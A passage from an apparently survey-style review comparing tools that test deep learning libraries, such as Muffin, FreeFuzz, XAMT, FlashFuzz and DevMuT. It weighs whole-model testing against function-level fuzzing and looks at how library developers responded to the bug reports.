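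A single-layer test with a tight enough tolerance could also have found this bug. At a variance of 1, in the first row of the table, the error is about 0.0005. PyTorch's default tolerance for float32 would allow an error of about 0.00001, so a test using it would have caught the bug. A test with a tolerance of 0.001, as in Keras's test of mean squared error, would have missed it. The model makes the error large enough to notice even with a loose tolerance.

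### Muffin against its single-layer version

Gu and colleagues built Muffin-UT (UT stands for unit testing) to test the value of whole models. Each of its models contains one layer of the kind under test, plus any reshaping that the layer's input and output require. The rest of the tool, including how it compares libraries, is the same as in Muffin, so the experiment changes only the models.

Muffin and Muffin-UT each generated 300 models. With the newest library versions, they produced the following results:

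| Result | Muffin | Muffin-UT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward inconsistencies | 45 | 24 |
| Loss inconsistencies | 5 | 6 |
| Backward inconsistencies | 4 | 5 |
| **All inconsistencies** | **54** | **35** |
| NaN results | 20 | 13 |
| Crashes | 21 | 8 |

Muffin found 54% more inconsistencies overall, but its entire lead came from the forward calculation. Muffin-UT found one more than Muffin in each of the other two stages. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that whole models are better at exposing errors in losses or gradients, even though the max-pooling example concerns gradients.

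As in the comparison with LEMON, one faulty library can account for two inconsistencies. The NaN figures also count the same layer type separately for each library. Muffin found NaNs in six or seven layer types per library, and Muffin-UT found them in four or five.

Gu and colleagues give another count, which uses a majority vote among the three libraries to identify the faulty one. By this measure the tools were much closer:

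| Stage | Flagged by Muffin | Flagged only by Muffin | Flagged by Muffin-UT | Flagged only by Muffin-UT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 24 | 9 | 19 | 3 |
| Loss | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Backward | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | **13** | **27** | **9** |

Muffin's lead falls from 54% to 11%, although the two counts may not cover the same library versions. In the votes, Theano was at fault for the forward results of 15 types of layer, but in the newest versions Theano and CNTK disagreed on only 13. The second count may therefore include some older versions.

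Each tool found problems that the other missed. When Gu and colleagues also counted crashes and NaNs, only Muffin found problems in layers and functions such as one-dimensional average pooling, a three-dimensional transposed convolution (a layer that usually enlarges its input) and the categorical cross-entropy loss. But Muffin-UT alone flagged nine layers or loss functions in particular libraries, so running whole models did not make single-layer tests redundant.

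The results also varied greatly with the data. Adding up the three stages and the three pairs of libraries gives these totals:

| Dataset | Muffin | Muffin-UT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | 9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15 | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 27 | 12 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 7 | 14 |
| Sine wave | 23 | 5 |
| Stock prices | 14 | 10 |

The same inconsistency can appear in several datasets, so these figures add up to more than the overall totals. Muffin found more inconsistencies on four datasets and Muffin-UT found more on two, including ImageNet, where it found twice as many. If the benefit came simply from putting a layer inside a model, the benefit should have been more consistent across datasets.

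### More layers and more time

Each tool ran 300 models, but Muffin tested far more layers. About half of its models should have been chains with up to 30 points. If every length was equally likely, these 150 or so chains would have contained about 2,200 layers, not counting the input layers. Muffin-UT tested 300 layers in total, and Muffin's other models would have made the difference larger.

This matters because many bugs depend on a layer's settings. Dividing the layers evenly among the 59 functions in the coverage measurement gives roughly five tests per function for Muffin-UT and at least 37 for Muffin. Suppose a bug appears with one in 20 combinations of settings, regardless of the surrounding layers. Five random tests have a 23% chance of finding it, and 37 tests have an 85% chance. Muffin could find more bugs just by trying more settings.

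The extra layers did not take a proportionate amount of time. Gu and colleagues report the time each tool took to generate and test 50 models:

| Dataset | Tool | Minutes | Inconsistencies | Inconsistencies per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Muffin | 24.8 | 27 | 10.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Muffin-UT | 15.9 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Stock prices | Muffin | 22.0 | 14 | 6.4 |
| Stock prices | Muffin-UT | 16.1 | 10 | 6.2 |

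For a tester with a fixed amount of computer time, Muffin has a substantial advantage over Muffin-UT on Fashion-MNIST but almost none on stock prices. These rates probably make Muffin-UT look slightly better than it is, because a longer run would repeat some of the inconsistencies it had already found.

The running times also suggest that whole models can be an efficient way to run many layers. Each test spends some fixed time on setup, such as building the model and starting the library, and a larger model spreads that time over more layers. This practical advantage is separate from any improvement in the layers' inputs.

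Chance may also have affected the result. Gu and colleagues tried five sets of library versions, but they did not repeat the experiment on the same versions with different random models. They note that Muffin found fewer inconsistencies in the older versions because it produced more crashes and NaNs. It still found more failures than Muffin-UT when inconsistencies, crashes and NaNs are counted together.

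### Inputs and thresholds in the single-layer tests

Muffin-UT did not search for inputs that might cause trouble. Gu and colleagues say it would need a way of varying its inputs to find the max-pooling disagreement. The experiment therefore compared whole models with a fairly weak form of single-layer testing. A stronger version could deliberately include arrays of zeros, repeated values, very large numbers and values with tiny variance.

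Some ordinary data already have these properties. Much of an MNIST image is uniform black background, so a max-pooling layer that receives the image directly will get many ties even without a ReLU before it. All of Muffin-UT's backward inconsistencies came from the three datasets of small images, where such ties are plausible, but Gu and colleagues do not list the layers responsible.

The NaN results are clearer evidence that the input matters. Muffin-UT tested single layers on all six datasets, but all 13 of its NaN results came from the sine-wave data. Muffin produced NaNs on every dataset. This may be because a sine wave contains negative numbers, while pixel values and stock prices do not unless someone rescales them. In a larger model, earlier layers can produce negative numbers from any of these datasets. If negative inputs caused the NaNs, adding some to the single-layer tests would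 be a simple alternative to building whole models.

Muffin-UT also used Muffin's threshold of 0.15, which is looser than many single-layer tests need. Rounding differences can grow as they pass through the layers of a whole model, so the threshold has to allow for them. In a single-layer test, both libraries start with the same input, and a difference has few steps in which to grow. The batch normalization bug changes an output of about 1 by only 0.0005 when the variance is 1. Muffin-UT would miss this difference, but a threshold of 0.0001 would catch it.

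Muffin is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it requires neighbouring layers to agree closely, so one disagreement can hide later bugs in the same model, including any in the loss function. In single-layer models, a bug in one layer can't hide a bug in another, which may explain why Muffin-UT did slightly better on losses and gradients.

A fairer experiment would record the inputs, weights and settings of every layer in Muffin's models and then run each layer separately on the same libraries. If the separate tests found the same bugs, the models would have helped only by supplying useful tests. Any bugs that the separate tests missed would depend on the connection between layers. A comparison with an equal number of randomly generated single-layer tests would show how much the inputs from earlier layers had helped.

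### What happens when the rest of the model is removed

Wang and colleagues, the LEMON researchers, did something similar on a smaller scale when they used models with only one layer to recheck the bugs LEMON had found. If a bug still appears in a one-layer model, the other layers aren't essential to it. Those layers may still have helped LEMON find the bug by producing the right input, or LEMON may have given the remaining layer unusual weights.

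These checks suggest that many of the faults required the right input but not the whole model. AUDEE relies on the same idea when it runs a suspect layer separately to locate a bug.

Reproducing a bug is much easier than finding it. Once a tester knows that equal values cause a disagreement in max pooling, a window containing two zeros is enough to reproduce it. Before that, the tester would have to think of trying equal values or generate them by chance. A whole model with ReLU layers produces them even if the tester doesn't know they matter.

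This makes the two kinds of test useful at different stages. A tester can use whole models to look for unexpected failures, then reduce each failure to a single layer to find the cause. The tester can then add the reduced test to the library's unit tests, where it will run quickly and catch the same mistake if it returns.

Gu and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, describing testing with generated models as "an effective supplement to unit testing", partly because released libraries still contain bugs after passing their unit tests. Their experiment supports using both methods, since each found problems that the other missed. It does not show how much of Muffin's lead came from the inputs that earlier layers produced, because Muffin also tested many more layers and Muffin-UT was not designed to vary its inputs.

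## Comparisons with tools that test one function at a time

Muffin-UT tested each kind of layer only a few times and did not choose difficult inputs. Function-level fuzzing is a much stronger alternative to whole-model testing than Muffin-UT is. A function-level fuzzer calls one library function hundreds or thousands of times with different arguments and checks for crashes and wrong results.

### The case for testing functions

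A model is a sequence of function calls. If a bug depends only on the arguments of one call, a tester can record that call while the model runs and repeat it on its own. In principle, function-level tests can therefore find every bug that a whole model exposes, except those that depend on several calls.

Tools that test one function at a time can reach much more of a library. *Free Lunch for Testing* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,900 TensorFlow functions for building models, training them and calculating with arrays, while CRADLE's 30 models call only 59 functions. A convolution inside a model also has to fit the layers on either side of it, whereas a direct call can use any array and settings that the function permits.

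As with single-layer tests, a tester can set a stricter threshold. A disagreement also shows which function is responsible, whereas CRADLE's users needed one to two hours to trace each bug.

Testing a function on its own depends on finding arguments that it accepts. Python functions do not have to declare the types of their arguments, and many accept more than one type for the same argument. For example, the padding of a PyTorch convolution can be a number, a pair of numbers or a string such as "same". A fuzzer that chooses arguments at random will therefore mostly produce error messages.

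### How FreeFuzz reuses real calls

FreeFuzz, a tool by Wei and colleagues, collects valid arguments for library functions by running existing code. This code comes from the documentation of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the libraries' own Python tests and about 200 published models. Whenever it calls a library function, FreeFuzz records the types and values of the arguments. FreeFuzz recorded calls to 1,158 of the 2,530 functions it monitored.

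FreeFuzz then alters one or more arguments of a recorded call in three ways:

- **Type:** It changes the kind of argument, for example by turning a float32 array into a 16-bit one or a four-dimensional array into a three-dimensional one.
- **Random value:** It keeps the type and draws a new value at random.
- **Recorded value:** It borrows a value that another function received for an argument with the same name and type.

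When borrowing a value, FreeFuzz prefers functions whose definitions look similar. It counts the single-character edits d that turn one definition into the other, and computes

s = 1 − d / (length of the longer definition).

The probability of choosing a function with similarity s is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the candidates. If three candidates have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are 44%, 32% and 24%. The preference for similar functions is mild, so unusual values can still be chosen.

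FreeFuzz found one PyTorch crash by borrowing an argument value from a similar function. A recorded call to a two-dimensional convolution used the padding mode "reflect", which fills the border with a mirror image of the data. When FreeFuzz passed "reflect" to a three-dimensional convolution, PyTorch crashed, although its documentation lists that mode as valid.

FreeFuzz detects wrong results by comparing the outputs of each call on a CPU, on a GPU with cuDNN and on a GPU without it, so it needs only one library. Running a single PyTorch convolution layer on random inputs was enough to expose one bug. The outputs added up to −523.5 with cuDNN and −601.6 without it, and the CPU result showed that the version without cuDNN was wrong.

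FreeFuzz also runs a metamorphic test of speed, since a calculation in a less precise format should take less time. One PyTorch function took 0.377 seconds with 16-bit numbers but 0.101 seconds with float32, and the developers accepted this as a performance bug.

FreeFuzz found 49 bugs in PyTorch 1.8 and TensorFlow 2.4. Replaying the recorded calls unchanged exposed seven of them, so comparing processors was useful even without new inputs. With type changes turned off, FreeFuzz found only 13 of the 28 PyTorch bugs. LEMON's mutation rules change layers and weights but not number types, so they would not produce tests that rely on type changes.

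FreeFuzz may still miss the kind of input that Gu and colleagues say whole models produce. In the FreeFuzz paper's example of a recorded convolution, the tool stores the input array's shape and number type, then fills a new array with random numbers. If it does the same for a pooling call recorded inside a model, the new input could lack the zeros that ReLU had passed to the original call. One of FreeFuzz's mutation rules can reuse recorded array values, which may restore some of these patterns.

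### FreeFuzz against LEMON and CRADLE

Wei and colleagues compared the tools on TensorFlow 1.14, because LEMON and CRADLE support neither PyTorch nor TensorFlow 2. They replaced FreeFuzz's own larger collection of models with LEMON's and gave it the documentation and developer tests for that version of TensorFlow. They also ran FreeFuzz with LEMON's models alone.

| Tool and starting material | Functions called | C and C++ lines covered | Time |
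|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz with documentation, tests and models | 313 | 35,473 | 7 hours |
| FreeFuzz with LEMON's models only | 30 | 30,488 | 20 minutes |
| LEMON | 35 | 29,766 | 25 hours |

Using all its sources, FreeFuzz called nine times as many functions as LEMON in less than a third of the time, but it covered only 19% more lines. Many Python functions rely on the same C++ code, so calling another function may add little coverage. CRADLE's unaltered models call nearly twice as many functions as LEMON's original models but cover 522 fewer lines.

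Most of FreeFuzz's lead over LEMON in line coverage came from its starting inputs. Before either tool mutated anything, FreeFuzz's recorded calls covered 3,900 more lines than LEMON's models, and mutation widened the gap to 5,707. The full comparison is therefore mainly evidence that documentation and developer tests exercise code that popular models don't use.

The second row of the table compares the two kinds of mutation more fairly, because both tools began with the same models. FreeFuzz covered only 722 more lines than LEMON (2.4%), but it took one seventy-fifth of the time. LEMON's mutations added just five functions and 277 lines to what the original models covered. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, since the coverage of both tools barely changed when the researchers repeated the main comparison five times.

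Line coverage may understate the value of testing with whole models because it doesn't count combinations of functions. The tools also use their running time differently. LEMON passes many inputs through every altered model and compares several libraries, whereas FreeFuzz makes short calls within one library.

The bug counts favour FreeFuzz even more strongly. Wei and colleagues report that LEMON and CRADLE could detect only one of the 49 bugs that FreeFuzz found. But 28 of the 49 were in PyTorch, which neither tool can run, and the other 21 were in a version of TensorFlow that neither supports. The comparison also covers only bugs that FreeFuzz found. Starting with LEMON's bugs would probably favour LEMON, particularly as many of those were in Theano, CNTK or MXNet.

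The comparison did not include Muffin, which appeared at the same conference as FreeFuzz. Muffin calls many layers and loss functions that LEMON does not, so LEMON's poor coverage is weak evidence about generated models in general. Muffin's function count is not comparable with FreeFuzz's 313 because Muffin's count covers only a short list of relevant functions.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that FreeFuzz may miss bugs that require a sequence of calls. The experiment keeps the library version constant and, in one run, the starting models too. It does not show how many bugs each approach would find in the same library with the same method of comparison.

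### Related functions and short sequences

FreeFuzz cannot test a function that none of its sources call. DeepREL, by Deng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference*, gets around this by borrowing inputs from related functions in the same library. It looks for two kinds of relation:

- **Same value:** Two functions should return the same result. PyTorch's vsplit, which cuts an array into vertical pieces, should match the more general tensor_split when the latter cuts along the first dimension.
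- **Same status:** Two functions should both succeed or both fail. Average pooling and max pooling return different numbers, but an input that suits one should normally suit the other.

DeepREL pairs each function with the ten whose names, arguments and descriptions are most similar. It then works out how to pass the arguments of one to the other, and checks the relation between them on up to 100 recorded calls. If the relation holds, DeepREL generates 1,000 new inputs and looks for any that violate it. When DeepREL manages to call a function in one round, it can reuse that function's inputs for other functions in the next.

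The tool called 2,973 functions and found 162 bugs. However, not every pair of functions provides an independent check. TensorFlow contains thousands of functions that exist for compatibility with old programs or give direct access to low-level code, and two functions that run the same code will return the same result even when that code is wrong.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes TitanFuzz, which tests a chosen function by generating small programs that call it. The language model Codex writes the programs, and a second model, InCoder, replaces parts of them with new code. TitanFuzz prioritises programs that call many different functions and pass results through long chains of calls. It then runs the programs on a CPU and a GPU and compares the results.

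Comparisons usually class TitanFuzz as a function-level tool because it targets one function at a time, but its tests can connect several operations, as a small model does. Two PyTorch bugs show how connecting operations helps.

The first bug involved taking the logarithm of an array and then the matrix exponential of the result. The logarithm of a negative number is NaN, so the final result should have contained NaN. It did on the CPU but not on the GPU. When Deng and colleagues passed the array containing NaN directly to the matrix exponential, the bug disappeared. It came from faulty synchronization between the two operations, so testing either function alone could not reveal it.

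The second bug was in a single function, clamp, which limits numbers to a given range. Computers store 0 and −0 differently but treat them as equal in comparisons. With a range of 0 to 1, clamp should have turned −0 into 0, but on the CPU it left −0 unchanged. Comparing the CPU and GPU outputs would show no difference, because 0 − (−0) = 0. The bug became visible when a second operation divided 1 by the output, which gave minus infinity on the CPU and plus infinity on the GPU.

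Both examples support testing connected operations, but each needed only two operations, without a complete network or a second library. Deng and colleagues point out that model generators rarely place a matrix exponential after a logarithm, because they mostly use standard layers.

### XAMT matches functions across libraries

Comparing a function's results on a CPU and a GPU misses any mistake that both versions share. A tool can catch such mistakes by calling equivalent functions in different libraries, but it first has to identify them. *DLLens*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), uses language models for this, while XAMT mainly uses names, arguments and trial runs.

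The first version of *XAMT* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) matched functions from four libraries to their PyTorch equivalents. It sorted 839 functions into 238 groups and found 17 bugs. In August 2026, Duan and colleagues extended the tool to seven libraries: PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, JAX, MindSpore, PaddlePaddle and Chainer. The new version no longer requires every group to include a PyTorch function.

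XAMT builds the groups in four steps:

1. It gives equivalent names a common form. PyTorch's clamp and TensorFlow's clip_by_value, for instance, both become "clip".
2. It matches the arguments. A library may call the direction of a calculation "dim", "axis" or "axes", and XAMT treats all three as the same argument. It also translates settings with opposite meanings, such as "ascending" and "descending".
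3. It runs each pair of functions on an ordinary input and keeps the pair if their outputs differ by no more than 0.001.
4. It links the matching pairs into groups and runs every member of a group again on the same input. It keeps the group only if all the members agree.

The last step is necessary because small differences can add up. Suppose three functions return 1.0000, 1.0008 and 1.0016. The first agrees with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.0016.

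XAMT examined 20,202 pairs, of which 11,591 passed, 1,448 failed and 7,163 had no common form of call that the tool could use. This produced 676 groups containing 2,563 functions, and about two thirds of the groups covered at least three libraries.

The trial runs could hide real bugs, since a function that is wrong on ordinary inputs will disagree with its equivalents and be excluded. Duan and colleagues therefore examined the 184 pairs that ran but gave different results, and attributed every case to an unsuitable match or an acceptable difference. They also checked a separate sample of 50 pairs that had passed, and all were comparable.

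### Searching for larger disagreements

XAMT spends 60 seconds on each group, or roughly 12 hours in total. It starts with a valid input and changes array values, shapes or settings. It tries ordinary numbers as well as negative zero, extremely large and small values, NaN and infinity.

To guide the search, XAMT measures how far the outputs are from their average. For n functions with outputs y₁ to yₙ and an average output ȳ, the score is

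S = [(‖y₁ − ȳ‖² + … + ‖yₙ − ȳ‖²) / n] / (‖ȳ‖² + mε),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared elements, m is the number of elements and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three libraries return 2, 2 and 5. Their average is 3, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, and S is 2/9, or about 0.22. If a changed input produces 2, 2 and 8, S rises to 0.5, which counts as an improvement. After 20 changes without an improvement of at least 0.001, XAMT starts again with a new input.

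Regardless of the score, XAMT reports a crash if one function crashes while another succeeds, and an inconsistency if the outputs have different shapes, have NaN or infinity in different positions, or differ by more than 0.001. Because this limit is absolute, it can flag harmless rounding in large numbers, so a person has to examine the reports. Near 100,000, for example, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.008 apart.

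### What XAMT's 72 cases show

The search produced 109 initial reports, and Duan and colleagues kept 72 after reproducing and examining them. Four were crashes and 68 were inconsistencies. Developers had confirmed 25 of the 72 as bugs, and most of the others were still waiting for a decision.

One confirmed bug was in TensorFlow's inverse error function, which tends to infinity as its input approaches 1. For the largest float32 number below 1, the correct result is about 3.83, but TensorFlow returned infinity. A generator that draws random numbers between 0 and 1 would almost never pick this input. XAMT is designed to test values close to such limits, so it doesn't need an earlier layer to produce them.

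In another case, a Keras function that checks whether two numbers are close treated infinity as different from itself. In a third, JAX built a matrix from two lists that each contained NaN and filled the whole matrix with NaN instead of only the correct positions.

Duan and colleagues then tried to repeat 60 of the cases on both a CPU and a GPU. Ten used MindSpore functions that they could not run on a compatible GPU. In the other 50, the CPU and GPU results agreed, although the results from different libraries had not. A tool that compared only the two processors would have missed these problems on these inputs, though it might have found some of them with other inputs.

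The researchers also ran FreeFuzz and DeepREL on the affected functions that each tool supports, letting each tool generate its own inputs and apply its own checks. FreeFuzz found two of 15 problems and DeepREL found one of 11, with one unclear result for each tool. Because the comparison starts with problems XAMT had already found, it shows that the tools complement each other, but not which would find the most bugs overall.

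XAMT's results depended on its choice of inputs as well as on the comparison between libraries. Without boundary values, NaN and infinity, it reproduced the conditions for 50 of its 72 cases. With all the inputs but without the disagreement score to guide it, it reproduced 47. Both figures probably exaggerate the benefit of the full version, because the 72 cases came from the full version's own run.

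XAMT shows that a tester can compare libraries without building a whole model, so CRADLE's success in finding disagreements between backends is not, by itself, evidence in favor of testing whole models. Muffin-UT relied largely on random numbers, but a function-level tool does not have to.

But XAMT does not fully replace Muffin. It compares outputs rather than gradients, so it would miss the max-pooling bug in which Theano returned the right output but the wrong gradient. It skips layers such as batch normalization unless it can give every library the same weights, stored statistics and mode (training or inference). It tests operations separately, so it cannot find bugs that appear only when several are combined. It also ran Keras on TensorFlow, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence of a correct result than agreement between independent libraries.

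### Fuzzing guided by code coverage

FlashFuzz uses an approach common in testing other kinds of software. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further inputs from it. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, applied libFuzzer, an existing fuzzer of this kind, to 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions.

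The fuzzer produces strings of bytes, and a short program for each function turns them into arguments. A language model writes this program from the function's documentation. For example, the program for PyTorch's remainder function divides the first byte by 12 and uses the remainder to select one of 12 number types. A byte of 19 leaves 7, which selects float32, and 20 leaves 8, which selects an 8-bit integer. Later bytes set the array's shape and contents.

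This is fast but limits the numbers that FlashFuzz can test. Each input has only 128 bytes, enough for at most 32 float32 numbers, and the program fills any remaining places with ones. A 16 × 16 float32 array would therefore consist mostly of ones.

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with three other function-level tools. ACETest and PathFinder derive conditions for valid inputs from the library's code, and TitanFuzz uses a language model. For each pair of tools, the researchers tested only functions that both support and allowed ten minutes per function. They counted distinct crashes:

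| Tool compared with FlashFuzz | PyTorch: FlashFuzz / other tool | TensorFlow: FlashFuzz / other tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 5 / 0 | 21 / 3 |
| PathFinder | 5 / 0 | 16 / 5 |
| TitanFuzz | 17 / 1 | 25 / 13 |

FlashFuzz's numbers vary because each row covers a different set of functions. Speed is a likely reason for its lead. On the PyTorch functions that both tools covered, FlashFuzz generated about 161 million valid inputs, compared with TitanFuzz's 127,000.

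FlashFuzz's advantage in coverage was less consistent. Qin and colleagues report coverage 101% to 213% higher than the other tools', but they also call the differences from ACETest and TitanFuzz on TensorFlow marginal. The figures therefore probably express FlashFuzz's coverage as a percentage of the other tools', so 101% would mean a lead of 1%.

The comparison uses the same functions, library versions and time per function for each tool, but not the same computing hardware, since TitanFuzz used GPUs to generate its programs. FlashFuzz also calls the C++ code directly, which avoids the delay of starting a new Python program for each test. Calling C++ directly can cause false alarms in TensorFlow, which performs some of its checks in Python, so Qin and colleagues reported a bug only if they could reproduce it through Python.

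In a longer campaign, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, including 14 differences in behaviour between CPU and GPU. One of these differences was in a TensorFlow function that adds a constant to each channel of an array. For a certain two-dimensional input, the function ran on the CPU but crashed on the GPU.

The campaign allowed eight hours per function. Testing all 1,813 functions for that long would take about 14,500 hours of machine time, although many tests can run at once. Examining a possible bug took another 10 to 30 minutes.

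The comparison included no tools that generate whole models. The results show that function-level fuzzing has improved considerably since FreeFuzz, but a comparison of crashes provides little evidence about models that silently compute the wrong result. Information other than coverage can also guide fuzzing. The tool in *Your Fix Is My Exploit* found 37 bugs by using a language model to identify, from the checks in a function's code, unusual inputs that might cause errors, and then trying similar inputs on other functions.

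### Four model-level tools on 120 operators

*Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* made a different comparison by rerunning CRADLE, LEMON, AUDEE and Muffin. It used models with 120 operators in total and averaged the results of three one-hour runs per dataset.

The tools ran on the same machine with the same time limit, but they could not all test the same libraries. CRADLE and LEMON could test TensorFlow, Theano, CNTK and MXNet. AUDEE could not test MXNet, and Muffin ran only on TensorFlow and Theano and did not work with the speech data. A low count for Muffin could therefore reflect fewer opportunities to find bugs.

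The study also introduced its own generator, Gandalf, which learns from earlier tests which operator to add next. To reduce false alarms, Gandalf uses 15 rules to make models equivalent in different libraries. One rule covers the momentum setting, where 0.9 in one library can mean the same as 0.1 in another. Only 3.1% of Gandalf's reports were false alarms.

To isolate the effect of guidance, the study replaced Gandalf's guidance method with random choice or with the search methods of LEMON and AUDEE, and kept the rest of the generator the same. The bug counts in this comparison probably include repeats, because they are higher than the 50 distinct bugs Gandalf found in the main evaluation.

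| Guidance | Images | Text | Speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf's | 12 | 12 | 113 | 137 |
| Random choice | 9 | 5 | 49 | 63 |
| LEMON's | 7 | 10 | 11 | 28 |
| AUDEE's | 13 | 19 | 99 | 131 |

Gandalf's method found the most bugs overall only because of the speech data. On images and text together, AUDEE's method found 32 bugs and Gandalf's found 24. Random choice produced the most varied models in all three areas but found fewer than half as many bugs as Gandalf's method. Greater variety therefore did not reliably reveal more bugs, even though the two had seemed linked in the study's earlier runs.

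The study did not include a function-level fuzzer. Running one on the same 120 operators, with the same libraries, time limit and method of comparison, would show which of these bugs a tester could have found without building a model.

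## Developers' responses, known bugs and failures in use

Most of the bug counts so far come from the researchers who built each tool. Library developers provide a partly independent check, since they decide which reports to accept and which bugs to fix. Another check is to run the tools on old library versions with known bugs and count how many of those bugs they find.

### Reported, confirmed and fixed

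Developers confirmed a much smaller share of the bugs found by LEMON than of those found by FreeFuzz. Wang and colleagues report that developers confirmed seven of the 24 bugs LEMON found and fixed one. Wei and colleagues report that developers confirmed 38 of the 49 bugs FreeFuzz found as previously unknown.

*DevMuT* (Mu, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) alters models in the ways that developers do. *CrossProbe* (Guan, Bai and Liu, 2025) uses a language model to turn a bug report about one library into a test of another.

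| Tool | What it runs | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON | Whole models | 24 | 7 (29%) | 1 |
| COMET | Whole models | 38 | 27 (71%) | 8 |
| DevMuT | Whole models | 117 | 63 (54%) | 24 |
| NNSmith | Models for compilers | 72 | 58 (81%) | 51 |
| FUEL | Models with and without compilation | 104 | 93 (89%) | 53 |
| FreeFuzz | Single functions | 49 | 38 (78%) | 21 |
| XAMT | Single functions | 72 | 25 (35%) | 23 |
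| CrossProbe | Short programs | 19 | 13 (68%) | 3 |

The two compiler tools have the highest percentages, but there is no clear difference between whole models and single functions. The percentages also depend on much more than the quality of the tools.

The word "confirmed" has several meanings. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* reports 37 bugs. Developers had fixed eight and replicated another 19, which they were still investigating. Replicating a result shows that it is real, but developers may still decide that it is not a bug. Conversely, some of FreeFuzz's 11 other bugs may be real bugs that developers already knew about. Guan and colleagues list ten confirmed bugs separately from three resolved ones, so the table adds them together, but XAMT's 25 confirmed bugs already include the 23 fixed ones.

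The choice of library matters even more. Duan and colleagues break down XAMT's reports as follows:

| Library | Reports | Confirmed | Pending | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Keras | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| JAX | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| PaddlePaddle | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| MindSpore | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Chainer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The developers of the first four libraries had dealt with 30 of the 31 reports they received and confirmed 24 of those 30, or 80%. XAMT's overall confirmation rate of 35% is low mainly because 40 reports to the other three libraries were still pending, and it could rise a great deal if developers confirm them.

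Researchers also differ in how they count bugs. When Mu and colleagues ran COMET on newer libraries, it reported 320 crashes, which they inspected and reduced to six distinct bugs. Developers confirmed three of the six and fixed one. COMET also found four distinct NaN bugs, all of which developers confirmed, but no inconsistencies. The COMET row in the table combines these ten bugs with 28 from the original study, in which Li and colleagues counted 32.

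### Bugs in models that nobody would build

Developers sometimes acknowledge a bug but decline to fix it because the model is artificial. The NeuRI researchers reported that PyTorch gave inconsistent results for a linear layer combined with batch normalization. In an exchange reproduced by Mu and colleagues, PyTorch's developers preferred to fix bugs in models that people use rather than in models generated by a fuzzer. McKeeman had described a similar reaction from C compiler developers.

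Developers have limited time, so it is reasonable for them to give low priority to bugs found with artificial models. But this can underestimate a bug's importance, because an artificial model may be the first to expose a mistake that also affects ordinary models. Developers do sometimes act on such bugs, and they fixed most of those that NNSmith found with randomly generated models.

To make the DevMuT tests more realistic, Mu and colleagues interviewed six people who test deep learning frameworks at large internet companies. Each had more than four years of experience. They described how developers usually change a model, for example by replacing a group of layers, the loss function or the method of adjusting the weights, and which changes developers avoid, such as placing one two-dimensional convolution directly after another.

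Mu and colleagues turned these answers into seven mutation rules and nine constraints. Six constraints guide the mutations, and the other three remove models that run too slowly or produce implausible outputs or gradients. The tool runs each model on PyTorch, JAX and MindSpore, and compares outputs, memory use, speed, loss and accuracy.

The greater realism did not clearly make developers more likely to fix the bugs. They fixed 24 of the 117 bugs DevMuT found and eight of the 38 COMET found, which is 21% in both cases. The two tools tested different libraries at different times, so this is only a rough comparison. Developers labelled eight of DevMuT's reports as important.

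The wider range of checks has a clearer benefit. Of the 63 confirmed bugs, 21 appeared during training and 14 when developers saved, exported or deployed a model. In one case, a digit classifier that DevMuT trained with MindSpore reached about 99% accuracy, but from the 164th pass through the data its loss became minus infinity and then NaN. Accuracy fell to 9.8%, roughly the rate for random guessing among ten digits.

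Developers traced the failure to the cross-entropy loss function and fixed it. This loss can never be negative for ordinary class labels, so the negative result was clearly wrong even without a second library for comparison. Once the long training run had found the values that caused the failure, a unit test could probably reproduce it.

Another classifier's memory use grew from 0.7 GB to 5.7 GB after a day and 9.4 GB after two days, because MindSpore did not promptly release data it had stored. Its developers gave the problem their highest priority. The model's outputs could have been correct throughout, so a tool that compared only outputs would have missed the problem.

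DevMuT takes about 45 minutes to look for bugs in each model, compared with a few seconds for COMET and Muffin, and 22% of its reports are false alarms.

### Theano and CNTK had already reached the end of development

Muffin found 39 bugs, 35 of them in Theano and CNTK, and development of both libraries had ended well before Muffin appeared in 2022. MILA, the Montreal research institute behind Theano, announced in September 2017 that it would stop adding features after version 1.0 and provide only minimal maintenance for another year (Lamblin, 2017, quoted in *I understand that MILA has found that it doesn't need to continue*). Version 1.0 was released in November 2017 (Bocco, 2017, *Announcing Theano 1.0.0*), so the promised maintenance ended around November 2018.

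CNTK lasted slightly longer. Microsoft (2019) said that version 2.7, released on March 29, 2019, would be the last main release. It planned no new features and would consider minor releases for bug fixes case by case.

Muffin's results are evidence that generated models can expose real mistakes, because a wrongly computed average is a bug even in a library that no one maintains. But they are weaker evidence of what the method would find in a library that many people use and developers actively repair. Gu and colleagues mention just one bug that developers had confirmed in TensorFlow, the only one of the three libraries still under active development.

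The lack of active developers also makes unconfirmed reports harder to interpret. LEMON and AUDEE also tested these two libraries, so LEMON's low confirmation rate may partly reflect a shortage of people to answer the reports. However, Mu and colleagues note that developers did confirm 16 of AUDEE's 26 bugs.

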